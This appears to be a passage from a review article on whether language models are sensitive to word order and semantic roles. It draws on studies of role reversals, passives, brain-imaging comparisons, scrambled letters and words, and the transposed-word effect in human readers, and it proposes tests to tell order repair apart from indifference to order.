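People also get more from an invented word, or pseudoword, than models do. English words beginning with "gl", such as "glitter" and "glow", often have to do with light, and regularities like this help people guess the meaning of a new word. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that large language models show little of this sensitivity, so an equal test would have to control for the sound and spelling of the pseudowords. No one gave the pseudoword version of *CxMP* to people, so the contrast with human ability rests on Kako's experiment, which used different questions.

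Recent models can get far more meaning from text with nonsense words than the Llama result suggests. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in texts with random strings and asked large language models to recover the meaning. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Nothing in that sentence alone indicates a chair, so the model presumably drew on the surrounding text as well as the grammar. Longer passages give a model many more patterns to use than the single sentences in *CxMP*, and recovering the gist of a story is a different task from deciding which of two people received a gift.

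## Reversed roles and scrambled text in recent large models

When a test swaps the names in a sentence about giving a gift and asks who received it, the best recent models usually answer correctly. But the vectors that even fairly recent models compute for whole sentences seem much less sensitive to who did what.

In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) compared such vectors with brain activity. They wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. Each set contains a base sentence, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and variations on it. Some add modifiers or replace a word, and others exchange the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

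The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these, both sentences come from the same set and share much of their vocabulary. Only these pairs test whether a model is sensitive to sentence structure, because the others combine sentences from different sets, which a model can tell apart by their words.

Thirty people read each sentence four times in a 7-Tesla MRI scanner. For every pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two vectors were. A model's score is the correlation between these two sets of similarities, after a correction for differences in sentence length. They compared four approaches:

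- The word average takes the mean of fixed word vectors, so it ignores order.
- The transformer score is the average over five models that turn a sentence into one vector: ERNIE 2.0, SentBERT, DefSent, AMRBart and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. None of them is a chat model.
- The graph approach converts each sentence into a diagram of who does what and counts the links that two diagrams share.
- The hybrid approach has GPT-4 label the parts of each sentence by role, such as agent (who acts) or patient (who is acted on), and then compares the word vectors role by role.

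The word average gives the cameraman sentence and its reversal exactly the same vector. The hybrid compares the words that fill the same role, such as "cameraman" and "director" as agents. Each matching role scores 0.5 plus the cosine of the two word vectors, weighted 3 for the verb and 2 for each main participant. If every swapped pair of nouns had a cosine of 0.3, the weighted total would be $3\times1.5+3\times2\times0.8=9.3$, compared with 13.5 for two identical sentences.

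### Brain activity and people's ratings

Fodor and colleagues also had 502 people rate the similarity of sentence pairs online. The table shows the correlations with the brain's language network and with these ratings. The last row is for the ratings GPT-4 gave when they asked it to rate the pairs directly.

| Approach | Brain, related pairs | Ratings, related pairs | Ratings, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
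| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 | 0.510 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 | 0.564 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 | 0.416 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.683 | 0.461 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | | 0.838 | 0.616 |

The word average had negative brain scores on the related pairs because it rated role reversals as very similar, while the brain patterns for them were relatively different. The transformers made the same error to a lesser degree. The word average and the transformers matched the brain equally well across all 5,778 pairs, so this ordinary comparison would not have shown the difference between them.

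Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a sentence representation the way the brain does, but the brain scores are weak support for this. On the related pairs, people's own ratings were almost uncorrelated with the brain data, and their correlation was lower than the hybrid's. Two halves of the raters agreed closely (0.954), so the ratings were not just noise. Fodor and colleagues suspect that comparing many near-identical sentences changed how people rated them, and the readers in the scanner were different people doing a different task. Still, if ratings of meaning do not predict the brain patterns, a correlation of 0.070 is weak evidence about meaning.

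The transformers matched the ratings nearly as well as the hybrid did (0.661 versus 0.683). The hybrid got its roles from GPT-4, itself a transformer, and GPT-4's direct ratings beat every other approach. Fodor and colleagues' claim concerns the similarity between sentence vectors, and they stress that their results do not show that transformers fail to represent roles.

They also examined Llama 3 8B layer by layer, using the average of its word vectors. On the related pairs, the correlation with the brain was strongly negative in the first two layers, slightly positive in the next two, and moderately negative in all later layers. The early positive values probably reflect the sentences' length and visual form. Averaging may have hidden some role information, as it can hide the difference between "law school" and "school law".

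All the sentences are single active clauses, so the results may not extend to other structures. In its assessment of an earlier version, *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025), *eLife* called the evidence solid but noted that the stimuli were highly controlled.

### Passives and reversals

A passive sentence changes the word order but keeps the roles, which makes it a useful comparison for a reversal. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used both. The researchers wrote four variants of each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and measured how close each variant's vector was to the original's. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B without fine-tuning. For BERT they used the vector of the whole-input marker, and for the three decoders that of the final full stop, which can draw on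 the entire sentence.

| Variant | Same roles as the original? | Closeness in all four models | Closeness for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | no | 1st | low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | yes | 2nd | high |
| The attorney rescued the writer | yes | 3rd | high |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | no | 4th | low |

People grouped the variants by role, rating the passive and the synonym version about equally close to the original and the two reversed versions about equally far from it. All four models placed the plain reversal closest to the original.

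Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the vectors more than roles do, but a bag-of-words model with good word vectors would probably rank the variants in the same order, because the ranking follows shared vocabulary. The reversal contains exactly the words of the original, the passive adds "was" and "by", the third variant replaces every noun and verb, and the fourth does both. The experiment does show that roles have little influence on overall similarity, which is where the models differ from people.

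In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for role information in any part of the vectors. They used 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve structures that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". Each structure appeared with the man as giver and with the woman as giver. They trained a linear classifier to decide, from the difference between two sentence vectors, whether the sentences had the same giver. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, for all 66 possible choices of test structures.

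Accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, and guessing would give 50. GPT-2's fifth layer did best, averaging about 63 percent, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which structures were left out. The classifier had evidently learned something that worked for some sentence types and led to wrong answers on others.

BERT's attention heads gave a clearer result. For each head, the researchers took only the attention weights between the main words of a sentence. The best head, in layer 11, reached 79 percent, and its accuracy varied little between structures. In this head, the verb and the thing given attended more to the giver than to the receiver, in active and passive sentences alike. Picking the best of 144 heads flatters the figure a little, but several other heads also did well. (The comparable human figure of 70.3 percent is the share of participants who rated same-role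 pairs as more similar, so it does not show that BERT is better than people.)

These findings are compatible with those of Papadimitriou and colleagues, whose probes identified a noun's role from that noun's own vector in BERT's later layers. Denning and colleagues' first classifier used only one vector for the whole sentence, which could easily have lacked role information present in the vectors for "man" and "woman".

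### How a small difference can decide an answer

A model can answer a role question correctly even if its sentence vectors hardly change when the roles do. Suppose that a sentence vector has a part $c$ for its words and topic, and a part $r$ for who acted, which points in the opposite direction when the roles are reversed. Let $c$ have length 1 and $r$ length 0.2, at right angles to each other. The similarity between "The lawyer saved the author" and its reversal is then

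$$\cos(c+r,\;c-r)=\frac{1-0.04}{1+0.04}\approx0.92$$

The passive has the same $r$, but suppose that its grammatical form adds another part $s$, of length 0.5 and at right angles to both. Its similarity to the original is

$$\cos(c+r,\;c+r+s)=\sqrt{\frac{1.04}{1.29}}\approx0.90$$

The reversal has a higher cosine similarity to the original than the passive does, as Denning and colleagues found. But a later layer that responds only to the direction of $r$ would get 0.2 for the original and the passive and −0.2 for the reversal, which is enough to identify the rescuer every time. Cosine similarity weights each part of the vector in proportion to its size, while a network can learn to use one small part and ignore the rest.

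When a chat model answers "Who saved the author?", attention gives it access to the separate vectors of "lawyer", "saved" and "author" in the original sentence, so it does not need a sentence vector. The embedding models in the brain study had to compress each sentence into one vector, and the researchers then reduced each pair of vectors to a single number.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured how far a word's vector moves in one recent decoder, Llama-3.2-3B, when the subject and object of a sentence swap places. For example, they compared the vector of "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". These reversed sentences were a control in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, a study of words like "bank" and "mouse". The table shows the median cosine distance, where 0 means that the two vectors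 point in the same direction.

| Layers | Same word, roles reversed | Same word, different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| Middle | 0.223 | 0.546 |
| Late | 0.190 | 0.482 |

Reversing the roles moved a word's vector less than half as far as changing the word's sense did. Some of this small shift must come from position alone, because in a decoder the vector for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" depends only on "The cat" and so cannot encode that the cat is the one chasing.

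Scott and colleagues then tested whether small distances matter. They copied the vector of an ambiguous word from one sentence into the same place in another and let the model continue. When they copied in late layers, about 95 percent of the model's ten most probable next words matched the sentence the vector came from, even though the vectors for the two senses were closer together there than in the middle layers. If they read the prediction at the position they changed, late copies would have a large effect almost automatically, but the result still shows that two vectors can be fairly similar by cosine and lead to very different predictions. They did not run this test on the reversed sentences, so it is still unknown whether the shift for "cat" affects answers about the chase.

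### Can models put scrambled text back in order?

A model that gives the same answer when a text is shuffled may first be working out the original order. This explanation requires that models can restore scrambled text.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) found an early sign of such an ability in *Unnatural Error Correction*. They scrambled the letters inside each word of recent news text but kept the words in order. GPT-4 turned "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" back into "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". Even with every word fully scrambled, it removed 95 percent of the edits separating the scrambled text from the original. When answering questions about the text, it kept 87.8 percent of the advantage that the original text gave it over text with letters replaced at random. The weaker models did much better when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place.

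This repair relies on word order. The words around "Meatsrs" limit what it can be, partly because they come in the usual order. A shuffled sentence keeps its words intact but loses that order, so a model that can repair scrambled letters may not be able to repair scrambled sentences.

*Word Form Matters* (2025) looked for the same kind of repair inside models by comparing, layer by layer, the vector of each original word with the vector of the last piece of its scrambled version. The two vectors became more similar in deeper layers. With light scrambling they became nearly identical in meaning, but with heavier scrambling a difference remained even in the last layers.

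Whole sentences are harder to test because shuffled words often fit together in more than one way. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this problem by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each of which has one conventional order. They gave twelve models all 23 wrong orders of each expression and asked for the original expression and its meaning. Choosing an order at random would succeed about 4 percent of the time. The table shows the share of scrambled expressions that some of the models restored.

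| Model | Answering directly (%) | After a line of reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.1 | 62.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 21.6 |

The models restored 25.2 percent of the expressions in simplified Chinese but only 5.7 percent in Korean, barely better than guessing. A Chinese character usually has a meaning of its own that hints at the whole expression, while a Korean syllable often does not. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models would probably do better.

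Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, tested sentence repair with small GPT-2 models pretrained on scrambled English, so that the models could not rely on earlier knowledge of normal word order. They then fine-tuned the models on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and normal sentences. Given fully shuffled speech transcripts with about twelve words per sentence, a model restored 23 percent of the sentences exactly. It also recovered many of the grammatical links in the others, scoring 0.51, compared with 0.18 for the scrambled input.

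On book sentences averaging 47 words, exact recovery from a full shuffle fell almost to zero, though the model still wrote fluent English with related words a natural distance apart. A bigger model with normal pretraining would surely restore more, but it would face the same basic difficulty. A longer list of words can form many more good sentences, including ones that mean something different from the original.

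### Tolerance without repair

Models can sometimes answer correctly from shuffled text without restoring its order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* found that models still reached the right answers to mathematics problems from shuffled solutions. Hiding every digit in those solutions reduced accuracy to zero, while hiding the letters raised it by 4.7 points. The models were probably picking out a number, which remains intact when words are shuffled. On programming problems, shuffling the words of the written reasoning lowered accuracy from 55.9 to 0.25 percent for OLMo, from 50.3 to 31.1 percent for GPT-OSS and from 63.5 to 27.2 percent for DeepSeek. A program depends on its order, which the models could not reliably recover.

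Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, suggest why small changes of order do little harm. In a Llama 3.2 model, they found that the score with which one word attends to another is close to a simple sum:

$$w(q,k,d)\approx f(q,d)+g(q,k)$$

Here $q$ is the vector of the attending word, $k$ is the vector of the word it attends to, and $d$ is the distance between them. The sum had a correlation of 0.959 with the real scores. If a word moves two places, only the distance term $f$ changes, and it may change little. The model therefore attends to roughly the same words as before without restoring their order first.

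They tested this on questions about scientific papers by moving some of the text's tokens short distances. Accuracy was 42.5 percent on the original text, 42.3 percent with 5 percent of the tokens moved, and 37.4 percent with half of them moved. The drop under heavy shuffling shows that the model is sensitive to token order.

However, an average over long documents can hide the cases that matter here. Swapping "dog" and "man" moves each word only three places but reverses the meaning of the sentence. Moving one word in twenty within a scientific paper would seldom produce a grammatical reversal like this, and when it did, the nearby words would usually make the correct reading clear.

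### Readers who miss transposed words

People overlook small changes in word order too. Many readers accept "I met my friend kind at the station" as correct, or are slow to notice the mistake. Psychologists call this the transposed-word effect and disagree about its cause. Some think readers take in several words at once and are unsure of their exact positions from the start. Others think readers identify words one at a time, then correct the order by inferring what the writer meant.

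Kondo and Yano (2026), in *Readers can recognise multiple words at a glance but out of order*, briefly showed Japanese readers the words together, leaving little opportunity to read them from left to right. The effect still appeared in the readers' judgements and pupil measurements. Kondo and Yano conclude that fast parallel processing can produce it. Inference may still contribute when people read at their normal pace.

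Readers' uncertainty about word position is like the tolerance that Han and Ji describe in models, and later correction is like repair. Under either account, readers can miss a transposition and still use word order, since the same people have no trouble with "the dog bit the man". Their tolerance also has limits. A full shuffle is much harder for them than a swap of two neighbouring words, and the two experts who labelled shuffled NLI pairs often got them wrong.

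### Telling repair from indifference

When a sentence is fully shuffled, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model reconstructs the original order or ignores order, because even a model that reconstructs as well as possible has only the words to go on.

Researchers should therefore also test the same model on intact sentences with reversed roles. If it tells the reversals apart and still gives the same answers on shuffled text, general indifference to word order cannot explain why its answers stay the same, though the model might still be relying on a few telling words without restoring the original order.

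A more specific test would compare a model's answers with its own reconstructions. Researchers could scramble "The judge called the lawyer" in several ways, ask the model in one run to restore each version, and ask in a separate run who made the call. If the model repairs a sentence before answering, it should answer "the lawyer" whenever its reconstruction puts the lawyer first, even though the judge made the call in the original. A model that ignored order would give the same answer to every scrambled version. The runs should be separate because asking the model to restore the sentence may prompt a repair it would not otherwise make.

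The internal vectors offer another test, modelled on the letter experiments. If a model internally restores the order of scrambled words, its vectors for a scrambled sentence should become more like those for the intact sentence in deeper layers. The existing sentence-level evidence suggests the opposite. In the 2026 comparison of pairs of models, where one received normal sentences and the other scrambled ones, the effect of scrambling grew with depth. That study compared different models, so it would be worth repeating within a single model.

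Kang and colleagues' results also allow a rough check of whether models understand scrambled expressions better when they restore more of them. A line of reasoning raised the share of expressions that DeepSeek-V3.2 restored from 20.1 to 62.2 percent, but the score for its explanations of their meaning only rose from 0.472 to 0.482. GPT-4o's restoration rate rose 14 points, while its explanation score fell slightly. If the explanations had depended on restoring the order, they should have improved too. It seems that the models could often get the meaning of these familiar expressions from the characters without putting them in order.
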